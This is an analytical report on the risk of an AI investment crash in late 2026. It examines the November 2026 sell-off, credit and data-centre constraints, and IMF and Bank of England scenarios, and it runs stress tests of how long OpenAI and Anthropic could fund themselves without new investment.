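Krugman doubts that even the hyperscalers are safe. Investors have valued them as if each would be another Microsoft, with decades of huge profits ahead. He thinks they could end up more like WorldCom, the telecoms company that went bankrupt after the dot-com boom, because cheap Chinese models may stop them from earning much on AI. The WorldCom comparison seems to fit OpenAI better than Google or Microsoft, whose older businesses would still make money if AI did not.

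It is also unclear how much of the industry's income would survive a crash. *If an AI financial bubble popped*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the worry with a simplified case in which Nvidia gives OpenAI a dollar, OpenAI gives it back, and both appear to have earned a dollar although no customer has bought anything. In practice, Nvidia's investment in OpenAI does not count as OpenAI's revenue, but the chips OpenAI buys with it count as Nvidia's sales. When such deals stop, chipmakers lose income at once, but a lab's subscribers can keep paying.

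Even a company that could afford to continue might choose to slow down. Google spends as much as it does partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors. If both failed, Google could train its next model a year later and still be ahead, unless a Chinese developer was close behind.

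## What could make the industry contract sharply

How badly a crash would hurt the labs depends partly on its cause. A fall in share prices does little harm to AI development if companies keep spending, but a company that cannot borrow, or cannot get permission to build a data centre, has to spend less. Several of these problems happened at the same time in November 2026.

### The November 2026 sell-off

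*Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) traces the sell-off to the US midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to curb AI data centre construction. US shares rose overall the next day. But on 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4%, its worst day since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%.

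Investors were already nervous when the election hit the market. According to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), AI shares had been swinging for months because expensive borrowing threatened to slow construction. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had risen above 5.3% in October. Critics also thought AI shares cost too much.

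Shares in chipmakers and data-centre builders fell furthest. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that AMD lost 17.3% and CoreWeave 9.8%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost only 2% to 4%. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", one of the smaller companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record high. The seller of this insurance, called a credit default swap, pays out if the borrower defaults, so the price rises when investors think a default is more likely. This matters more for AI development than the fall in CoreWeave's shares, because lenders who see more risk charge more for the next loan or refuse it.

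Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and soon returned. In the week of 16 November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The following Monday, the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, rose more than 6%.

| | 5 November | Whole of November |
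|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −2.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −3.8% |
| Nasdaq-100 | −6.4% | more than −4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −24.5% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | −5.3% | −10.7% |

The monthly figures for the S&P 500, Nvidia and the Kospi come from *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网. That article puts the Nasdaq Composite's fall at 2.7%, smaller than the 3.8% in the table, which comes from 24 Live Newspaper's *এআইয়ের জোয়ার সত্ত্বেও নভেম্বরে মার্কিন শেয়ারবাজারে পতন*. The 3.8% figure fits better with the Nasdaq-100's loss in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026).

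After these swings, the S&P 500 ended the month only nine points below its close on 5 November, and the Nasdaq Composite ended slightly above its close that day. The Composite was then about 11% below its October record, well short of the 20% fall in Mowshowitz's forecast. The Nasdaq-100 was still up about 7% for the year.

Spending plans changed much less than share prices. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data centre projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, a much smaller step than cancelling them. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now thinking about building abroad.

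The analyst Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, had expected growth in their capital spending to peak in 2028 or 2029. After the election he moved the peak to 2027. He was predicting slower growth, and still expected the companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Three weeks later, the Bank of England also expected AI companies to need more finance in 2027 than in 2026. None of this coverage mentions a hyperscaler cutting its total budget. On this evidence, share prices fell in November and the neoclouds found it harder to raise money, but spending had not yet fallen.

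### When revenue falls behind the contracts

Labs order compute before they have the revenue to pay for it. If customers spend less than a lab expected, it has to raise the difference from investors who have just seen it miss its forecast. If the investors refuse, the lab must renegotiate or default, and its cloud company orders fewer chips, so spending falls along the whole supply chain regardless of what happens to share prices.

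The labs' revenue has grown very fast so far. But Anthropic and OpenAI have together promised to pay about $1.6 trillion, by Mowshowitz's estimate for Anthropic and Zitron's for OpenAI. Their revenue could keep growing quickly by the standards of other industries and still be too low to cover the payments.

AI profits could cause trouble just by arriving late. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed late profits among the risks, along with overvalued returns and weaker public trust. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made a similar point in October. She thought people expected too much of AI in the short run, because new technology takes time to spread through an economy. If productivity did not rise at once, they might lose patience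 and pull out their money.

Such a crash could happen even if AI proves as useful as its supporters hope, as in Amodei's warning about growth that comes a year late. Investors may also notice a shortfall sooner than they used to, since a publicly traded lab has to publish its results every quarter.

### Dearer or scarcer credit

Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop the largest companies from building. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports a Federal Reserve estimate that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. An extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $6.8 billion a year, less than 1% of the capital spending that Ives expects in 2027.

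Weaker borrowers are at greater risk because lenders may turn them away altogether, and they cannot easily sell shares instead. By 5 November, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month, so each company would have had to sell at least twice as many shares to raise the same amount. In October, two Australian data centre companies postponed their stock-market listings because markets were volatile, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. If neoclouds had to stop building, the labs that rent from them would get less compute than planned or have to order it from a hyperscaler.

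AI companies may be raising their own borrowing costs. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says that AI investment increases the demand for capital and may be helping to push up global interest rates. The IMF said in October that AI companies' bonds may compete with government bonds for the same investors, according to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026). Each new round of borrowing would then make the next a little more expensive, which could limit the boom even without bad news about AI.

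In a mild sell-off the effect can reverse. On 5 November investors moved money into US government bonds for safety, and the ten-year rate fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. A lower rate helps a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating but does little for CoreWeave, because lenders were also raising the extra interest they demand for the risk of default.

### Limits on data centres

Governments could slow the industry even if investors remained eager. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses threatened around 30% of the computing capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. After the election, Ives expected developers to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they were planning in the country, and up to 20% to face a much longer approval process. Oreskovic names Texas, Georgia and Ohio as the states where investors were most uncertain.

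Neither estimate implies that total compute would shrink. If the country had planned to add 20 gigawatts in 2028 and lost 30% of that, it would still add 14. Some of the missing six might arrive later or go to another country. "At risk" is also weaker than "lost", and UBS's 30% is a share of capacity, not a probability.

Government limits on building data centres would still reduce spending directly, because companies would have fewer places to install chips. They would also make compute scarce, whereas a fall in demand for AI would make it cheap, so the two would hurt different companies. Owners of finished data centres could charge more under building limits, while a lab might have enough money to train a larger model but nowhere to train it. A neocloud with a half-built site would be worst off, since it would owe interest on its loans and have nothing to rent out.

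### Cheaper rivals and slower progress

Low prices could hurt the labs even if AI were a great success. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that tougher competition could reduce the profit margins investors expect, which could cut investment and cause an abrupt market correction "even if productivity gains are realized". Investors had a similar fear in early 2025, when they sold AI shares because of DeepSeek's cheap model.

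A price cut can shrink a lab's research budget by a larger percentage than the cut itself. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and spends $5 billion on serving its customers, which leaves $5 billion for research and everything else. A rival then forces it to cut prices by 30%. If customers use the models as much as before, revenue falls to $7 billion and the cost of serving them stays at $5 billion. That leaves $2 billion for research and everything else, 60% less than before.

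Spending across the industry need not fall as far. Lower prices may lead people to use AI more, which would sustain demand for chips. Spending would shift from training new models to running existing ones, so chipmakers could do well while the labs that build the most advanced models struggled. The Bank of England reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had continued to improve since July, so the pressure on these labs is likely to continue.

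The same progress makes a stall in capabilities look less likely as a trigger for now. The Bank found that frontier AI in general had kept advancing, and most notably that AI agents had become more sophisticated. A stall could still reduce spending, even at companies with plenty of cash. Google can ignore nervous investors, but it would have little reason to pay for a training run ten times larger if it expected hardly any improvement. A stall would also delay powerful AI directly, even before any budget cuts.

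A serious accident might frighten investors even while the technology was still improving. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) mentions cyberattacks and "unsettling incidents" involving frontier models as possible causes of a loss of confidence. Share prices would probably fall first. Spending might follow, depending on whether customers left or governments imposed new rules.

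### Taiwan and a general recession

Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for their most advanced AI chips, and it makes most of them in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a major earthquake there could stop deliveries. Capital spending on AI would then fall because companies could not get the chips, even if they had the money and customers wanted more AI services. Existing chips would keep working and become more valuable, so the labs could continue to serve customers and train models on them.

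A halt in TSMC's chip shipments would be unusually hard to work around. A cash-rich company can keep buying chips when credit is scarce, and developers can look for sites abroad when one country restricts data centres, but neither cash nor a new site would help much if TSMC stopped shipping. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A year without deliveries would leave it unchanged, or slightly smaller as old chips wore out. None of the causes that AP and Reuters gave for the sell-off on 5 November involved Taiwan.

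A recession would work more slowly. Businesses would cut their software budgets, advertisers would spend less with Google and Meta, and lenders would become cautious. The risk of recession in late 2026 comes mainly from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). The IMF still expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, largely because AI investment was making up for the damage. Its forecast of 3.4% for 2027 assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March and that the boom in demand for AI moderates, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

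AI investment and the wider economy therefore support each other. A recession would reduce the labs' revenue, and a sharp fall in AI spending could cause a recession. Governments would have less room than usual to help. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, told reporters that most governments had little money to spare and that central banks would stay focused on inflation unless the shock pushed prices down (葛, 2026, *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*). This makes it less likely that a government would quickly fund AI development after a crash.

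### How a shock would spread

The AI industry has borrowed so much, in so many forms, that official estimates of the total measure quite different things:

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that hyperscalers issue in 2026 | more than $305 billion | Bank of England |
| Debt issued for advanced computing by October 2026 | more than $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
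| Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies | more than $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Hyperscalers' debts and their commitments outside the balance sheet | more than $4 trillion | Bank of England |

These amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together. The Federal Reserve also counts future payments in full, however distant, so the $3 trillion is a smaller burden than $3 trillion of debt today. Still, advanced computing's share of the bonds issued by nonfinancial US companies with good credit ratings rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

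Many of the commitments in the third row support other companies' borrowing. Suppose a developer with a weak credit rating wants to build a $10 billion data centre. A hyperscaler signs a long lease, and lenders finance the building because they trust the hyperscaler to pay the rent. The hyperscaler does not have to report the lease as debt until it starts. Lichtenberg notes that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of these loans. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers and other companies in the boom.

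A hyperscaler that leases a data center would still owe the rent if demand for AI disappointed, so the lease would protect the developer's lenders. The protection is much weaker when the tenant is OpenAI or Anthropic, because a lab may be able to pay only while investors keep funding it. Cloud companies with large orders from these two labs, such as CoreWeave, face the same risk.

Circular deals like Nvidia's with OpenAI, in which a supplier funds its own customer, add to the danger. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Even if the customers spent all of this funding on their suppliers, they would still need another $450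 billion from their own customers or other investors.

If a lab in such a deal got into trouble, its supplier's stake in it would lose value, and the supplier would also lose the sales it had expected. Investors would then expect lower profits from the supplier and see its own debts as riskier. Ordinary lending to a customer carries some of the same risk, but here a few companies are one another's shareholders, lenders and biggest customers.

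The Bank of England called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought it made stress more likely to spread. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, pointed out that when sentiment turns it is "hard to know where risk resides", so investors may sell healthy companies along with weak ones.

The long contracts also slow the fall in spending at first, because a hyperscaler that has promised to buy chips or rent a building still has to pay. Steady capital spending early in a crash would therefore be weak evidence about how bad the crash would get.

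In November the losses stayed mostly within the AI trade. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had worsened some price moves by reducing their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. It worried that in a more severe shock, investors who had lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds. Those sales would push interest rates up, whereas rates fell on 5 November, and would make credit more expensive for AI companies when they most needed it.

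### What the IMF has modelled

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes scenarios for how its main forecast might go wrong. In the worst of its three AI scenarios, AI falls short of its promise or AI companies earn much less than investors expected. Investors lose confidence, share prices plunge, US investment falls and Asian exporters suffer. In another, demand for AI holds up but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up. Interest rates and inflation rise for a while, and the benefits arrive later.

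Press accounts disagree about how much damage the worst case would do. 凤凰网 reports that it would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. 葛 says that in an IMF scenario, a retreat from AI investment lowers global output by up to 0.4 points by 2028, investment by 1.3 and consumption by 0.6. One of the accounts may have mislabelled the 1.3 figure, since the first applies it to growth and the second to investment.

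If the IMF is right, the effect on the world economy would be modest, but the effect on AI could be large. The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in assets of all kinds, so a 1.3% reduction would be about $400 billion. If most of that reduction fell on AI, it would equal more than a third of the $1 trillion that Ives expects technology companies to spend in 2027. However, the IMF measures the loss against its main forecast, so part of it might be forecast growth that doesn't happen rather than a cut from current levels.

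The IMF also tested how banks would cope with an AI-led market correction combined with an energy shock, inflation and higher bond rates. A sizeable share were vulnerable, but most held up, which makes a repeat of the 2008 banking crisis less likely. This does not protect the labs, which get much of their money from shareholders and technology companies.

The IMF stressed that its AI scenarios were not forecasts, and it did not say which was most likely. When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market professionals in September and October about the risks that worried them most, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the May survey. These percentages measure how many respondents were worried, not how likely a crash is.

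## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could outlast a loss of funding

If investors stopped funding AI labs now, Anthropic could probably pay its bills for about three years, even if its revenue stopped growing. OpenAI might last between eight months and two years. Anthropic's revenue covers nearly all of its current costs, and it has just raised a record sum. OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

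### The accounts side by side

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it has told investors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss, counting pay in shares | $0.6bn | $13.5bn |
| Operating result, leaving out pay in shares and Anthropic's donation charges | $2.5bn profit | $10.9bn loss |
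| Cash flow | $3.45bn gained in the first half of 2026 | $45bn lost in 2026 (expected) |
| Cash held | $122bn before its listing | not public |
| Latest fundraising | at least $81bn in November 2026 | seeking $20bn |
| Compute spending to the end of 2030 | $452bn committed | $856bn planned |

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of $10.9 billion for OpenAI's third-quarter loss, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times' figure of $13.5 billion, which includes pay in shares. That probably explains the difference. Pay in shares uses no cash, so the lower figure is a better guide to how long OpenAI's money will last. Four quarters of losses at the lower figure would total $43.6 billion, close to the $45 billion of cash that OpenAI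 expects to use in 2026.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion.

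Most of the net loss, which was $23.3 billion for the quarter and $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, exists only on paper. Anthropic raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for the right to 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the value of those shares rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. The company has to record the extra $2 billion as an expense, although it has paid out no cash.

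Changes of this kind made up $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). They were large because Anthropic's value was rising fast. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that investors had valued it at $965 billion, and in November it listed at $1.5 trillion. If its value had fallen, the same accounting rule would have produced a paper profit.

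Accounts also differ on how much the November listing raised. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, says $81 billion, while Dina says more than $100 billion. Dina's figure probably includes a separate $26 billion share placement, which *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists alongside the public offering.

OpenAI, meanwhile, is struggling to raise much less. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and given investors more time. Landymore reports that investors dislike how little they can see of its finances. OpenAI also hurt its case in September by putting its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

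Investors who refuse to pay one price may still accept a lower one. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion. At half that valuation, it could still raise $80 billion by selling roughly an eighth of the company, though existing shareholders would hate this. A complete loss of funding is therefore a much harsher scenario than anything OpenAI has faced so far.

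### How firmly customers are attached

Dina reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Relying on them for about $1.1 billion was a serious risk when Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion, but it now earns $1.1 billion in about six days.

Anthropic's customer base has also broadened. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each paid it more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had each paid over $1 million. The share of revenue that now comes from its two largest customers is not public.

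Few of these customers have committed to keep buying. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services it bills by use. Kahn reports that in June customers had contracts to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

OpenAI began as more of a consumer business, selling subscriptions to ChatGPT, but its president said in November that it now gets most of its revenue from companies. It therefore competes directly with Anthropic for more of its revenue.

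### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because they count different contracts and because Anthropic kept signing new ones.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | Deals with six partners in the confidential draft prospectus | KSL |
| $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125bn to $150bn starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
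| $630bn | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment | Tully |
| $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November | EconoTimes |
| $900.9bn | The same, in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

The smallest total comes from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. It consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic said that about 80% of the total either could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom deals make up almost exactly that share.

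*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) are based on the public prospectus of 26 October, which left the overall total blank. The November totals are the most complete because they include leases that have not started yet, but they still exclude compute deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

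About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in deals with termination rights or deals that begin only if certain conditions are met. The remaining $682 billion or so is hard to escape. Tully's figure for non-cancellable contracts, $441 billion, is lower because it is 70% of the smaller $630 billion total.

Anthropic owes only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. Another $380.9 billion is due between then and the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Late delivery would also postpone some payments. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

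### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan for compute spending through 2030, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's contracts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, traces the figure to a July 2026 presentation. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion. Zitron estimates that OpenAI must pay more than $800 billion by the end of 2030, which suggests that contracts cover most of the plan. However, OpenAI has not had to publish a breakdown of what it can cancel.

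The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would use up $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030. If compute costs $856 billion and outside money covers $278 billion, customers have to supply at least $578 billion, before OpenAI pays for staff or anything else. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, which would leave at least $438 billion to earn from 2028 through 2030. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) describes the projected revenue growth as tenfold.

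Backers can also scale back their plans. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but the deal became a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In July the two companies were discussing up to $250 billion of Nvidia support for a data centre that OpenAI wanted to lease in Ohio, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风* (2026). This kind of support would disappear in a crash, when OpenAI would need it most.

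### How long the money would last

A rough stress test can show how much time each company has. It rests on these assumptions:

- Neither company can sell shares or borrow, and suppliers offer no financing.
- Revenue stays at its third-quarter rate, which is $68 billion a year for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. In the harsher version it immediately drops 30%, to $48 billion and $28 billion.
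- Anthropic starts with $200 billion. This is the $122 billion from the October prospectus plus about $78 billion from the listing, after fees and the money that went to shareholders who were selling.
- Anthropic's compute bill follows its contracts, at $71 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.
- Anthropic's other costs stay at $18 billion a year, their third-quarter rate without pay in shares and donation charges.
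- OpenAI has $80 billion at the end of 2026. Its $122 billion funding round minus the year's $45 billion cash loss leaves $77 billion, and it had some cash before that.
- Neither company lays off staff, pays tax or earns interest on its cash.

If revenue stays flat, Anthropic takes in $68 billion in the first year and spends $89 billion, so its cash falls by $21 billion to $179 billion. After that it loses $67 billion a year and runs out of cash around June 2030. If revenue drops 30%, it loses $41 billion in the first year and $87 billion a year afterwards, and runs out around August 2029.

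OpenAI's future costs are harder to estimate. It forecasts revenue of $105 billion and a cash loss of $40 billion for 2027, which implies spending of $145 billion. If it spent that much while revenue stayed at $40 billion, it would lose $105 billion a year and run out of money in about nine months. That is too pessimistic, because some of the planned spending is for serving customers it wouldn't have. At the other extreme, if its contracts allowed it to hold spending at the third-quarter rate of $84 billion a year, it would last about 22 months.

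| Runway with no new funding | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue flat, spending rises as contracted or planned | 3 years 8 months | 9 months |
| Revenue down 30%, spending rises as contracted or planned | 2 years 10 months | 8 months |
| Revenue flat, spending stays at third-quarter rate | no limit | 22 months |
| Revenue down 30%, spending stays at third-quarter rate | about 20 years | 17 months |

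The OpenAI column depends heavily on the guess about its cash. If half of the assumed $80 billion has not arrived, each runway is half as long. The $20 billion that OpenAI is trying to raise would add only two to six months.

Even without a fall in revenue, OpenAI would need more money before long. If it met its forecasts for 2027, it would end that year with about $40 billion. The July projection implies cash losses of about $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, an average of $64 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would run out of cash in the second half of 2028.

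The table also shows that the risk to Anthropic comes from its future contracts. At its present level of spending, it could survive a 30% fall in revenue for decades. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations. More than three years without growth is presumably much worse than that scenario. It is also worse than the company's current position, since Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

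Anthropic could make its cash last longer by leaving its contracts with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. These could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and Anthropic could cancel most of the earlier xAI deals with 90 days' notice. If it could avoid all of that cost, it would have about $80 billion left at the end of 2030 with flat revenue, or run out of cash at about that time with revenue down 30%.

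Suppliers might also help. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If all of it survived the crash and Anthropic's revenue stayed flat, it would extend Anthropic's runway by just over a year. Broadcom has its own reasons to keep Anthropic going. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion.

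### What breaking even would do to research

A lab could also try to cover its costs from revenue by cutting research. The size of the cuts needed would depend on what share of its spending now goes to research.

Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.4 billion of that (27%) on serving customers and the other 73% on research and other internal uses. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but this is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay. The compute bill for the third quarter was about $9.9 billion, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). If the split has not changed, Anthropic now spends about $11 billion a year on compute for customers and $29 billion on compute for internal uses.

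OpenAI's latest full accounts are for 2025. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports that the company spent $34 billion, including $19 billion (56%) on research and development. If that share still holds at the present $84 billion a year, the research budget is about $47 billion, including staff.

If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic could spend $39 billion a year on research compute and still break even. That is a third more than it uses now, but about a third less than the roughly $60 billion its contracts would provide over the next year. If revenue fell 30% and the cost of serving customers stayed the same, it could afford $19 billion, a third less than it uses now.

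OpenAI would have to cut its research budget by about 93% to break even if its revenue stayed flat. If revenue fell 30%, it would lose about $9 billion a year even with no research, so it would also have to cut marketing, staff or free use of ChatGPT. The required research cut would be smaller if research takes a larger share of spending now than in 2025, as it may. But even at a 65% share, OpenAI would have to cut research by 80% on flat revenue, and if revenue fell 30%, it would still lose money after cutting all of it.

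Anthropic's smaller cut might be harder to carry out, because cancelling experiments would not release it from its compute contracts. It could try to rent out the idle chips, but renters would be hard to find in a crash. If it could not get out of the contracts, Anthropic would do better to keep using the chips for research. It could then go on training frontier models until shortly before it ran out of cash, and might look healthy from outside for most of that time.

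### Whether a lab that cuts research keeps its customers

A lab that breaks even can still fall behind, because the frontier depends on what the best-funded lab is doing. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Suppose two labs each use $29 billion of research compute a year. If one loses its funding and can afford only $39 billion the next year, while the other grows fourfold to $116 billion, the first will have a third as much research compute as its rival, despite having increased its own. If every lab had to cut back at once, the lab that lost funding might keep its place, because the frontier would also advance more slowly.

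Anthropic does not seem to think it could do well if it fell behind the frontier. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

The third quarter of 2026 is a small test of how customers respond when a lab's models fall behind. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its weaker position may have contributed, although Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Revenue still grew quickly, which shows that a lab can survive a brief loss of position. But the quarter provides little evidence about what would happen to a lab that had stopped trying to catch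 up.

Customers also leave because of price. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told staff in July that some heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had received very high bills and started looking for alternatives. Taylor was promoting a competing product, but Anthropic's accounts also show some pressure on prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A lab without a better model to sell would probably have to discount more.

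In Anthropic's favour, its net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. But Anthropic's models kept improving throughout that year, so customers had little reason to leave, and the figure is a poor guide to how they would behave if a rival's model were clearly better.

Losing customers would force further cuts. If Anthropic lost 10% of its flat revenue, it would lose $6.8 billion but save about $1.1 billion on serving customers. Its break-even budget for research compute would fall 15%, from $39 billion to about $33 billion. If that cut made its models worse and it lost another 10% of revenue as a result, it would have to cut again. OpenAI has much less room for further cuts, because breaking even would already require cutting almost all of its research budget.

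If a lab cut spending after losing funding, its finances could improve for the first few quarters even as it fell behind the frontier. Its costs would fall immediately, and it would still have its current models to sell, and perhaps another that was almost finished when the cuts began. Customers might not leave until a competitor released something better.

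## Whether large technology companies and Chinese developers would keep going

If investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest technology companies could still pay for frontier training with cash from their other businesses, though not for all the new data centres they plan to build. Chinese developers need much less money and get little of it from American investors, but they learn a lot from American labs.

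### What the hyperscalers earn and spend

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

Three of the four big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). The 2026 plans in this table come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

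| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Operating cash flow, Q3 | Capital spending, Q3 | Free cash flow, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | about $42bn | $75.9bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $195bn to $205bn | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | $135bn to $145bn | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | about $64bn | $45.2bn | $18.6bn |

The operating cash flow figures for Amazon and Microsoft are the sum of free cash flow and capital spending. Microsoft's figure is probably a little too high, because its capital spending includes leased equipment that it pays for over time.

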